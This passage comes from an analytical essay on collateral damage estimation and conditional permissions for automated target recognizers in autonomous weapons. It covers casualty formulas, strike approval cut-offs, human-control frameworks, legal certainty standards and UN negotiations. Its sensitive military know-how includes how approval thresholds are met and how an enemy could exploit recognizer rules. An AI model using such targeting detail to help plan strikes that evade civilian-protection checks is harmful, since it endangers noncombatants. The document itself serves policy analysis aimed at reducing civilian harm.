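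A "low" estimate therefore means each person's risk is below a limit, not that it is zero. Suppose 20 people are at a market just outside the radius, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious wound. The chance that at least one is seriously wounded is 64%, but the estimate is still "low" and the analyst never calculates a number of casualties.

### One strike from start to finish

Suppose intelligence officers report that an armed group is assembling rockets in a workshop on the edge of a town. Analysts record the workshop as positively identified, find that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and see no civilian use or chemical hazard. The figures in this example are invented.

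The Level 1 radius is 800 metres and contains about 200 buildings, so the estimate is high. At Level 2, the radius for guided bombs is 400 metres, and the estimate is still high. At Level 3, planners choose a small guided bomb with a delayed fuze, which reduces the radius to 120 metres. That area still contains several buildings but no outdoor gathering places. At Level 4, the bomb must explode inside the workshop, and the radius for nearby brick buildings is 35 metres. Part of an apartment block and one end of a school are within it, so the analyst must estimate casualties.

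The formula for each building at Level 5 is:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if it reaches only the outer half. Both buildings here are in the outer half.

| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Estimate, day / night |
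|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 3,600 | 2 / 5 | 0.25 | 1.8 / 4.5 |
| School | 1,200 | 40 / 0 | 0.25 | 12 / 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 14 / 5 |

The analyst compares the totals with the noncombatant casualty cut-off value, a number in the operation's rules of engagement. If the cut-off is 5, the strike is "low" at night and carries the restriction "Night attack only". A commander authorized to approve strikes at this level may order it after judging whether five casualties would be excessive for this target.

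If both totals were above the cut-off, the strike would need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority. If the apartments held six people per 1,000 square feet at night instead of five, the night estimate would be 6, and the strike could need that approval. If a corner of the apartment block lay in the inner half of the radius, the night estimate would be 18.

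### Misidentification and other exclusions

The estimate does not include the chance that the target itself is misidentified. In the example, analysts answered yes to the first question, and how sure they were had no further effect on the estimate. A no would have stopped the process. The Joint Chiefs reworded the question in 2015 to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who writes the estimate, who only confirms that someone has done it.

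The acceptable means of identification include "non-cooperative target recognition techniques", such as the radar analysis of fan blades described earlier. A recognizer's report can therefore help produce the "yes" at Level 1, but its error rate is not used in the later calculation. The regional commands write their own identification procedures, which may take error rates into account, but those procedures are not public.

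The omission can matter more than the figures the method calculates. Suppose analysts are 90% sure about the workshop, and that if they are wrong, it is a furniture factory with 12 people on the night shift. On average, the strike would harm 0.1 × 12, or 1.2, more civilians than the estimate shows, bringing the total to 6.2, which is above the cut-off. If they are only 60% sure, the total is 9.8. The worksheet shows 5 in both cases. A staff could use the higher totals as a reason to seek more evidence or a higher approval, but a low total could not excuse serious doubt about whether the target is lawful.

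The method requires more caution when a building's use is in doubt. If a target serves both military and civilian purposes, analysts count everyone in the affected part of it as a civilian casualty unless they have more specific intelligence.

The method also "does not account for unknown transient civilian or noncombatant personnel", such as people in passing cars or walking down the street. Analysts are supposed to study daily routines so that planners can avoid predictable crowds. The method leaves out "weapon malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, or altered delivery tactics", and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored rockets. In the workshop strike, a secondary explosion could be the greatest danger to the apartments.

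The instruction does not require an estimate for tank guns, machine guns, or aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 mm that crews aim directly, because the danger to civilians comes mainly from where the rounds land, not from the warhead's explosive effects. A tank gunner who uses a recognizer therefore fires without such an estimate, though the law of war still applies.

### How well the estimates perform

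Some of the best evidence on misidentification is in a footnote to the instruction itself, where the Joint Chiefs write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They give no figures and cite only "operational feedback". CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US Navy, found that misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. The first finding counts incidents and the second counts casualties, but misidentification is a major cause in both, so even a perfect estimate of harm to bystanders would have missed a large share of the problem.

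Neither figure measures how accurate the estimates are. Some of CNA's cases involved weapons that need no estimate, such as a sniper's rifle. In one, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. A direct test would compare the estimate for each strike with the casualties investigators later found. The Pentagon appears not to have published such a comparison, and investigators often can't establish how many people died under a collapsed building.

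Defense Daily quotes a call for such checks. Correcting estimates that were too high would let commanders carry out strikes they now avoid, and correcting estimates that were too low would protect civilians. Defense Daily also reports the Pentagon's position that the process is rigorous, that staff regularly update it using analysis of weapons and strikes, and that statistics on its effectiveness are unnecessary. The updates could well improve the blast and fragment tables, but they are less likely to reveal errors in population estimates unless someone counts the people killed.

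Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on analysis of several thousand incidents of civilian harm for *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. They point out that a precision-guided weapon does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target. They suggest using image recognition to fill some of the gaps in the estimate. Software could warn operators that people have entered the area, or that they have begun following a different vehicle from the one they identified. It could also compare the images used for the estimate with newer ones and flag changes, such as an extra car outside a house. These recognizers would make mistakes too, and a crew might take the absence of a warning as evidence that the street was empty.

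Some evidence suggests that careful planning need not weaken an army. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave more weight to civilian risk when planning operations, partly by establishing what normal daily life looked like in an area. CNA found that these measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the mission. Because the measures included much more than collateral damage estimates, the finding doesn't show how much the estimates contributed.

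### Whether a cut-off becomes an allowance

Critics of casualty cut-offs worry that commanders will treat the number as a quota of acceptable deaths. With a cut-off of five, a strike that may kill five people is easier to approve than one that may kill six, regardless of the target's importance. Planners also have a reason to adjust the weapon, the hour or their assumptions until the estimate is within the cut-off. Using a smaller bomb protects people, but assuming a smaller population lowers the estimate without making the strike any safer.

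In the clearest reported example, Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said that early in the war in Gaza the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The Israel Defense Forces replied that they assess the expected harm and military advantage of each strike individually. If the officers' account is right, the army used these numbers to set in advance how many civilian deaths each category of target could justify, and not only to decide who approved a strike.

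The US instruction uses its cut-off differently. When an estimate is at or below the limit, the commander must still consider whether the expected harm is excessive, because the estimate does not make the attack lawful. If the estimate is above the limit, the attack normally goes to a higher authority but is not forbidden. The Joint Chiefs say that Level 5 figures should never be presented as a precise "casualty count", and that the method should not be the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target. CICDE (2014), France's joint military doctrine centre, similarly presents its estimation method as a tool to support decisions "rather than a restrictive framework".

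This answers part of the criticism, since a commander who follows the instruction has to weigh every strike. But it doesn't show how hurried staffs behave, and the workshop example shows how much can depend on one uncertain population figure.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, though the public can't tell whether individual orders still contain such limits. Some advocates for civilians wanted to keep it. Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that a cut-off forces officials to discuss, before an operation begins, how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Without a number, that discussion may never take place, and outsiders have less basis for holding a commander accountable afterwards.

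### US civilian-harm policy in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon expanded its work on civilian harm after reviews of US operations in Syria, including a 2019 strike that killed dozens of civilians. Its 2022 plan called for closer study of where civilians were before an attack, and a December 2023 instruction applied the plan throughout the department, as Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) reported.

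The department has since dismantled much of this programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered the top commanders three ways to cut it. Nine chose the mildest, which would cut 65% of the staff but keep the programme running, and two rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", but Hegseth still made deep cuts.

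The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and assessed civilian harm, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Turse (2026) also reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center scrapped a database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told him that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, such as the US attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people in February 2026.

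As far as the public record shows, none of this changed the five levels or the weapon tables. The cuts affect the method's inputs, because fewer people study where civilians are and whether a target is what it seems, and they make its results harder to check. In August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that US operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting deaths in strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). To learn from that total, analysts would need to know how many of the deaths the estimates had predicted, and a database of past harm would have been a natural place to look.

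The administration has also lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who spoke to Allam (2026) for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. If so, a strike with the same estimate may now need approval from someone less senior. In July, Rose (2026) reported in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that lawmakers had said the cuts may violate the law. By late August, the department was considering partially restoring the programme. In September, the United States sent no delegation when a group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters to discuss civilian protection, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

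### What carries over to recognizers

The method shows that armed forces can work with permissions that depend on numbers. Specialists calculate the radii in advance, so an analyst under time pressure only has to measure a distance and check it against a table. Each "low" result comes with conditions that a crew can follow, such as using a particular fuze or attacking at night. Estimates go out of date, and greater risk can require a decision from someone more senior.

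In fast-moving situations, aircrew, forward observers and the soldiers who direct air strikes can make a "field" estimate from the same kind of tables, usually as a spoken report. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method that can increase risk, and it normally excludes Level 4. Crews with less time to check therefore get fewer options, which is a sensible precedent for recognizers.

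The method's treatment of unknowns is a less reliable guide. When analysts can't tell what a nearby building is made of, they may use an average radius for "unknown" structures. Applied to a recognizer, the same rule would assign the pooled error rate to a test cell with hardly any trials, which could make a barely tested condition look safe. The method is stricter about possible human shields, whom analysts must treat as protected if their status is unclear.

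The numbers themselves are harder to transfer. A given type of warhead throws fragments in much the same way in every war, and soil, terrain and nearby walls change the pattern within limits that engineers can study. The US military's weapons-effects group publishes new radius tables every year. An enemy can't make the fragments fly farther, though it can move civilians closer to the target. But it can change a recognizer's error rate overnight by putting nets over its tanks or using civilian trucks, and a table from last year's tests would not show the change.

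The population figures in the estimate are a closer parallel. Like the base rate a recognizer depends on, they describe people who move, so weapons tests cannot keep them current. The instruction therefore allows recent local observations to replace the standard figures, but the refined estimate is valid only while someone keeps watching the target and the people around it.

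## Proposals for conditional permissions for target recognizers

An order for a recognizer could follow the pattern of collateral damage estimates, and the invented four-cell test table has enough information to draft one. Testers compared the recognizer's false target rate on civilian trucks with a 3% limit. At short range, it passed on open ground (A) and failed in clutter (C). The results at long range were undetermined, both on open ground (B) and in clutter (D).

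### The four-cell table as an order

In the order below, "use" means that a crew may count the recognizer's report as identifying a vehicle's type. The crew must still judge whether the vehicle is hostile, and all other rules still apply. The distances in the order are invented.

| Cell | Where the vehicle is | Order | False reports a person would have to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the open, up to 1,500 m away | Use | None |
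| B | In the open, farther away | Use only if a second person confirms the type | 23% |
| C | Near trees or buildings, up to 1,500 m away | Do not use | 82% |
| D | Near trees or buildings, farther away | Do not use until testers have run 89 more trials without an error | 88% |

The last column shows how good a human check would have to be to keep the false target rate within 3% if the recognizer's true rate were at its upper confidence bound. In B, that bound is 3.9%, so rejecting one false report in four is enough. In C, the bound is 16.8%, and the person would have to reject more than four in five. That would be hard for someone looking at the edge of a wood, so the order requires confirmation in B but forbids the recognizer in C.

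If the force meets 1,000 civilian trucks in the country of woods and villages described earlier, the conditional order would cut false reports from about 62 under a blanket permission to two or three, even before any human check. But crews could use the recognizer for only 200 of the trucks. In the desert, the order would cut false reports from 18 to 9 per 1,000 trucks, and crews could use the recognizer for 900 of the trucks. These gains depend on crews near the trees making fewer mistakes by eye than the recognizer does.

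The order also keeps the difference between C, where the recognizer is known to be poor, and D, where nobody has tested it properly. But it leaves out the error rates and any variation within a cell. It treats a truck at 1,499 metres differently from one at 1,501, although the recognizer presumably performs almost the same at both distances.

The conditions also leave out traffic. If the recognizer detects 90% of real tanks, at least nine in ten of its tank reports in A will be correct only while there are no more than 20 civilian trucks per tank. If the false target rate in A is at its upper bound of 1.3%, that limit falls to about 8 trucks per tank. Staff could add a rule that crews stop using the recognizer when a road fills with civilian trucks.

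### Objections to the order

A condition is useful only if the crew can observe it at the moment of use. Crews can measure range with a laser rangefinder, but they have to judge whether a truck is "near trees or buildings". Suppose crews in the woods mistake one in ten of the trucks in C for trucks in the open. They would then treat 160 trucks as belonging to A, 60 of them wrongly, and the recognizer would report about 4% of the 160 as targets. That exceeds the 3% limit, although the recognizer is within the limit in A. To stay within it, crews would have to make this mistake with fewer than about 6% of the trucks in C. In the desert, making it with one in ten would leave the rate at only 0.6%, because few trucks there are in clutter.

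The order could tell crews to follow the stricter rule when in doubt, and software could help them sort vehicles into cells by comparing each vehicle's position with a map of woods and buildings. But the map won't show a new camouflage net, so testers should measure how well crews sort vehicles as well as how well the recognizer classifies them.

Additional rules also give crews more to forget or confuse, as the Black Hawk shootdown showed. But C and D require the same behaviour, so this order gives a crew only three instructions: use the recognizer in the open, get confirmation at long range, and ignore it near trees and buildings. The staff can keep track of the missing trials in D. With 240 cells, the staff would have to merge most of them, which would bring back some of the problems of pooling. Merging cells that have the same verdict is safer.

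An enemy who learns the order can park tanks near trees. Armies do that anyway because trees also hide vehicles from people, and a crew may still attack a tank there after identifying it some other way. A blanket permission would be worse, because the enemy could park among civilian trucks at the tree line and let the recognizer's mistakes draw fire onto the trucks. The enemy can also exploit the permission for open ground, for example by placing decoy tanks in a field. Staffs can keep the distances from trees secret and change them, but a patient enemy will eventually notice which vehicles survive.

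Human confirmation in B adds little if the second person looks at the same blurred image, because the person and the recognizer then tend to make the same mistakes. A crew member who accepts 90% of the recognizer's false reports would leave a rate of 3.5% at the upper bound, which is above the limit. A drone operator who views the vehicle from another side and accepts only 10% would leave 0.4%. The order should therefore require a different sensor or viewpoint, and require the second person to identify the vehicle before hearing the recognizer's answer. Both requirements take time, and some real tanks will escape.

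Finally, the 1,500-metre boundary may look more scientific than it is. Test planners chose it, and the verdict on A assumes that the 600 trials were independent. If they were repeated images of 60 trucks, the upper bound could be 7.7%, as in the earlier example. A would then need human confirmation, and the person would have to reject 61% of false reports. A blanket permission would depend on the same weak test, with no mention of it. A conditional order can at least specify the test, the software version and an expiry date.

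### Limits that the weapon enforces

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building software he called an "ethical governor" into weapons. It would check each proposed attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. The governor would rely on the information it received, so if the recognizer labelled a bus as a troop carrier, the governor would apply the rules for troop carriers.

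The more modest rule in Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other environmental and operational limits that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or ask its operator before continuing. Environmental limits could include the conditions in a test table, so a commander could require a drone to break off when its target drives into a wood. But a commander could also set only a time limit and an area on a map, which would include none of the table's conditions.

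The rule works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit. A clock can reliably detect a time limit, but a recognizer may give no sign that it is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. The Air Force recognizer that was 90% confident but right only 25% of the time would not have triggered a request for guidance. Such a request also requires a working radio link. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, points out that this burdens units with poor communications. On his reading, a weapon that cannot get new guidance must destroy itself or return to base. That wastes a weapon or a chance to attack, but it is safer than continuing without guidance.

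Existing weapons show why the choice of condition matters. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study from the University of Exeter, describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile air-defence radars, dives onto a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The signal that identifies the target is also the condition for continuing the attack, so the weapon can easily detect when that condition no longer holds.

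The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, recognizes targets from camera images. Normally, an operator assigns it a target before release. Its maker has suggested that a later version might automatically choose a second target if it can't find the first, and leaves it to each buyer's policy and rules of engagement whether to allow this. Unconditional permission would let the recognizer choose a target itself, instead of only finding one that a person has chosen. Conditional permission could limit the second target to open ground within a few hundred metres of the first.

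The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was a small flying munition designed to search for vehicles by itself. Deveraux cites former Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, who wrote that it tested successfully but never entered service because officials feared it would attack the wrong things, especially in larger or longer searches. At their cautious setting, the radar recognizers in the Air Force's 2005 review had 0.02 false alarms from clutter per square kilometre. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in a search of 5 km² and about 63% in a search of 50 km². If the submunition's errors followed a similar pattern, a commander could have allowed small searches and forbidden large ones.

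### Deveraux's framework and its example missions

Deveraux argues that US policy describes how to develop lethal autonomous weapons but gives commanders too little guidance on when to use them. He proposes four pillars:

- **Certification:** trained and certified operators take part in planning each use.
- **Authority:** orders state which commander may release the weapon. A division or joint task force might control the most controversial systems, while a brigade or battalion could control others.
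- **Restrictions:** planners limit the targets, the area and the time the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** units report and investigate mistakes, and share what they learn.

Restrictions could preserve the most information about a recognizer's errors. Deveraux suggests that policy could bar attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, which would prevent attacks caused by some of the most dangerous confusions in a test table. He opposes broader bans because they would make the weapons less useful, and prefers a checklist that planners fill in for each mission. The limits could change with the phase of the operation, as existing instructions for artillery do.

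In one of his example missions, drones form an "aerial minefield" over an area and attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. Operators can switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass, and it leaves no buried explosives behind. The limit on target type would protect most civilian drivers, but bulldozers also have tracks, and a recognizer that was not trained on them may classify them as targets.

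In another version, the drones watch a supply route and may attack if they see three or more vehicles, or a fuel tanker. This fits poorly with his suggestion of sparing wheeled vehicles that look civilian, since most supply trucks are wheeled. Three aid trucks would also satisfy the vehicle count. The mission is defensible only if planners know that civilians don't use the road, and they would need a way to stop it quickly if that changed.

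In a third mission, drones fly deep into enemy territory to hunt rocket launchers and command posts. Deveraux suggests the software could look for tents with heavy radio emissions. Requiring both features is a good idea, because an error in the image is unlikely to cause an error in the radio reading. However, a field hospital could also have both features, and he acknowledges that many of these strikes would go unobserved.

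Deveraux also imagines a defensive drone swarm that would protect a unit from enemy drones and aircraft. An operator would supervise it on a tablet, but the commander could remove that supervision if the enemy was about to overrun the unit. He argues that chaotic situations require less certainty about targets. Danger increases the benefit of firing, but smoke and jamming may also make the recognizer less accurate. Deveraux expects the swarm to have trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

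The framework includes no error rates. Deveraux thinks the military is unlikely to field a system that identifies targets poorly, so he leaves accuracy to the earlier pass-or-fail decision. His other pillars could help fill this gap. Certification courses could teach operators the test table, and his proposed mishap database, modelled on the one for aviation safety, could reveal conditions that testers missed. To calculate rates from the mishaps, units would also have to record the engagements that went well.

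### Open sky and ground close combat

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, proposes a simpler division. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. He rejects them for close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians and a figure in a window may be preparing to fire or hanging out laundry. In his view, the weapons lack the judgement to tell the difference, and more data and computing power will not provide it.

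Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement, and he gave permission to fire. His men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A sceptic could cite this as evidence that people make the same kind of mistake, even when several sources agree. Ramos accepts that software might have prevented the error by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he objects to letting the machine make the decision.

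His division is easy to teach and observe, and it reflects one of the largest differences in a typical test table. But low clutter only makes a recognizer unlikely to mistake the background for a target. It doesn't keep it from mistaking an airliner for one, and the Vincennes shot down an airliner over open water, so a rule for the open sky would still need conditions about civilian traffic.

In ground combat, Ramos's line would exclude autonomous fire even in A, where the recognizer passed its test. Supporters of the four-cell order might call that wasteful. Ramos could reply that the testers measured whether the software could tell a truck from a tank, but a soldier in close combat also has to work out what people intend.

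### Fuzzy logic and the number of human checks

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expected a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, more than analysts could check one by one. Their 2022 paper from the US Army War College, *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that software decide how many steps a person must verify for each target. The software would base this on the recognizer's confidence and the risk the commander will accept, which he sets on a dial. A person would always make the final decision to fire.

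The software uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. For example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Designers assign each combination a level of human involvement, where 0 is the minimum, 0.5 is moderate and 1 is the maximum. If the four levels are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the weighted average is 0.5. The software sets involvement to the minimum if the average is below 0.25, to the maximum if it is above 0.75, and to moderate in between.

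With maximum human involvement, a person verifies every step. With minimum involvement, the software handles everything up to the final decision. With moderate involvement, a person also steps in when the recognizer's confidence falls below a strict threshold or the estimated risk to bystanders exceeds one.

This approach makes the change at 1,500 metres in the four-cell order more gradual and adjusts the checks for each object. Its weakness is its reliance on the confidence score. If the Air Force recognizer had been connected to this system under a commander with a high tolerance for risk, its high confidence would probably have led to minimum human involvement. The last person in the process would then have had to catch the errors alone, perhaps with only the software's information.

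Lowrance and colleagues know that classifiers fail on unfamiliar images, such as winter scenes when they were trained on summer ones. They want analysts to search some sensor data without prompts from the software, which would also reveal targets the software missed. Their controller can take more inputs, so engineers could add the upper bound for the current test cell. With a bound of 16.8%, the controller could then require maximum involvement in C, regardless of the recognizer's confidence score. Lowrance and colleagues present a design and leave experiments to future work.

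| Design | Does it treat the four test cells differently? |
|---|---|
| Four-cell order | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09's rule | Only if the commander includes terrain and range in the limits |
| Deveraux's aerial minefield | No, unless planners add terrain or range to the limits on area and target type |
| Ramos's division | No, because a person decides every shot in ground close combat |
| Lowrance and colleagues' controller | Only if the recognizer's confidence falls in the harder cells |

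### How much certainty the law requires

An adjustable risk setting raises the question of whether a force may lawfully accept less certainty in some situations than in others. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. It does not set the required certainty as a percentage, and Sari shows how differently governments and experts have defined the standard.

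| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the protocol | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | No attack if there is "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Many lawyers reject the commentary's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari reports that Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the required certainty varies with the military advantage of the attack and the risk posed by a mistake. Sari agrees and thinks the search for a single threshold is misconceived. This view resembles the cost formula, and it would allow a staff to set different limits for a threatened aircraft carrier and a quiet road.

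The argument for a fixed minimum is that the attacker estimates both the advantage and the risk, and has reasons to exaggerate the advantage. The protocol also requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Norway's standard would forbid firing when certainty is only 20%, the level the formula gave for carrier defence. One Israeli officer reported that officers lowered Lavender's threshold because they had run short of targets. If so, even a varying standard would not justify the change, because the shortage neither raised the value of each target nor reduced the risk of a mistake.

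### Checking reliability as part of the law

Sari argues that verification includes assessing how reliable the information is, whatever the threshold. He divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one assessed. The US military's law of war manual lists a review of accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions.

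This makes error rates relevant to the legal argument. If a staff knows that a recognizer fails near trees but leaves this out of an order, the crew can't properly judge how far to trust the recognizer's reports, and the force would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible. Sari doesn't go that far, and the law requires only what is practicable, but adding a sentence about trees to an order takes little effort.

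With an autonomous weapon, people set the required confidence level beforehand, and the machine applies it to each object. Sari treats this matching as part of the reliability assessment. The matching is sound only if testing has shown that high scores mean few errors in the conditions where the weapon is used. He adds that a weapon like the Harpy checks for the feature that makes its target lawful, a hostile radar signal. A camera-based recognizer relies instead on learned features that tend to accompany a lawful target.

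According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. For an autonomous weapon, they must judge every strike it might make before they switch it on. The ICRC wants tight limits on targets, areas, durations and situations, because otherwise nobody could foresee all those strikes.

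Sari objects that the duty concerns the specific object attacked, which nobody can assess before the weapon has found it. If only people may make that assessment, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not. The two positions still lead to similar orders. The ICRC's position requires narrow conditions before launch, and Sari's requires checks that continue until the strike.

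One way to continue those checks is to program a weapon to break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Sari notes that this requires less of the software than weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but would make the weapon much less useful. The weapon would also need a recognizer that finds civilians reliably, and that recognizer would have its own miss rates.

### The UN draft rules of 2025 and 2026

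Government experts have been negotiating rules for lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their draft of 18 December, states that governments should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. It would prohibit using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The draft covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, so it would not apply to a recognizer that only advises a gunner.

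The draft does not mention reliability or error rates. Its limits would reduce the number of mistakes per mission but not the share of attacks that go wrong. If one attack in ten hits the wrong object, a weapon limited to five attacks per mission will average one mistake every two missions, while one limited to fifty will average about five per mission. The draft's closest equivalent to a test table is a provision that governments should use testing and realistic simulations to understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects "in different circumstances". It doesn't link the results to the limits on use.

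A revised draft of 5 June 2026 made the appropriate level of human judgement and control depend on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Sari considers that principle sound but points out that the draft doesn't explain how control should vary or which tasks people may hand to the weapon. A test table could supply part of that explanation, with more human involvement in B than in A.

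The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair presented it to governments the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He described a requirement for control and human judgement, along with risk-reduction measures that depend on understanding a weapon's effects in different circumstances. He mentioned no numerical limits. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

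Other governments also resisted firm commitments. The US delegation had refused to accept the term "human control" in March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. Another United Nations transcript records that Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

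*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the November review conference from authorizing treaty negotiations, and that talks will continue until 2028. Meanwhile, governments that want permissions to depend on error rates can write that into their own orders without an international agreement.
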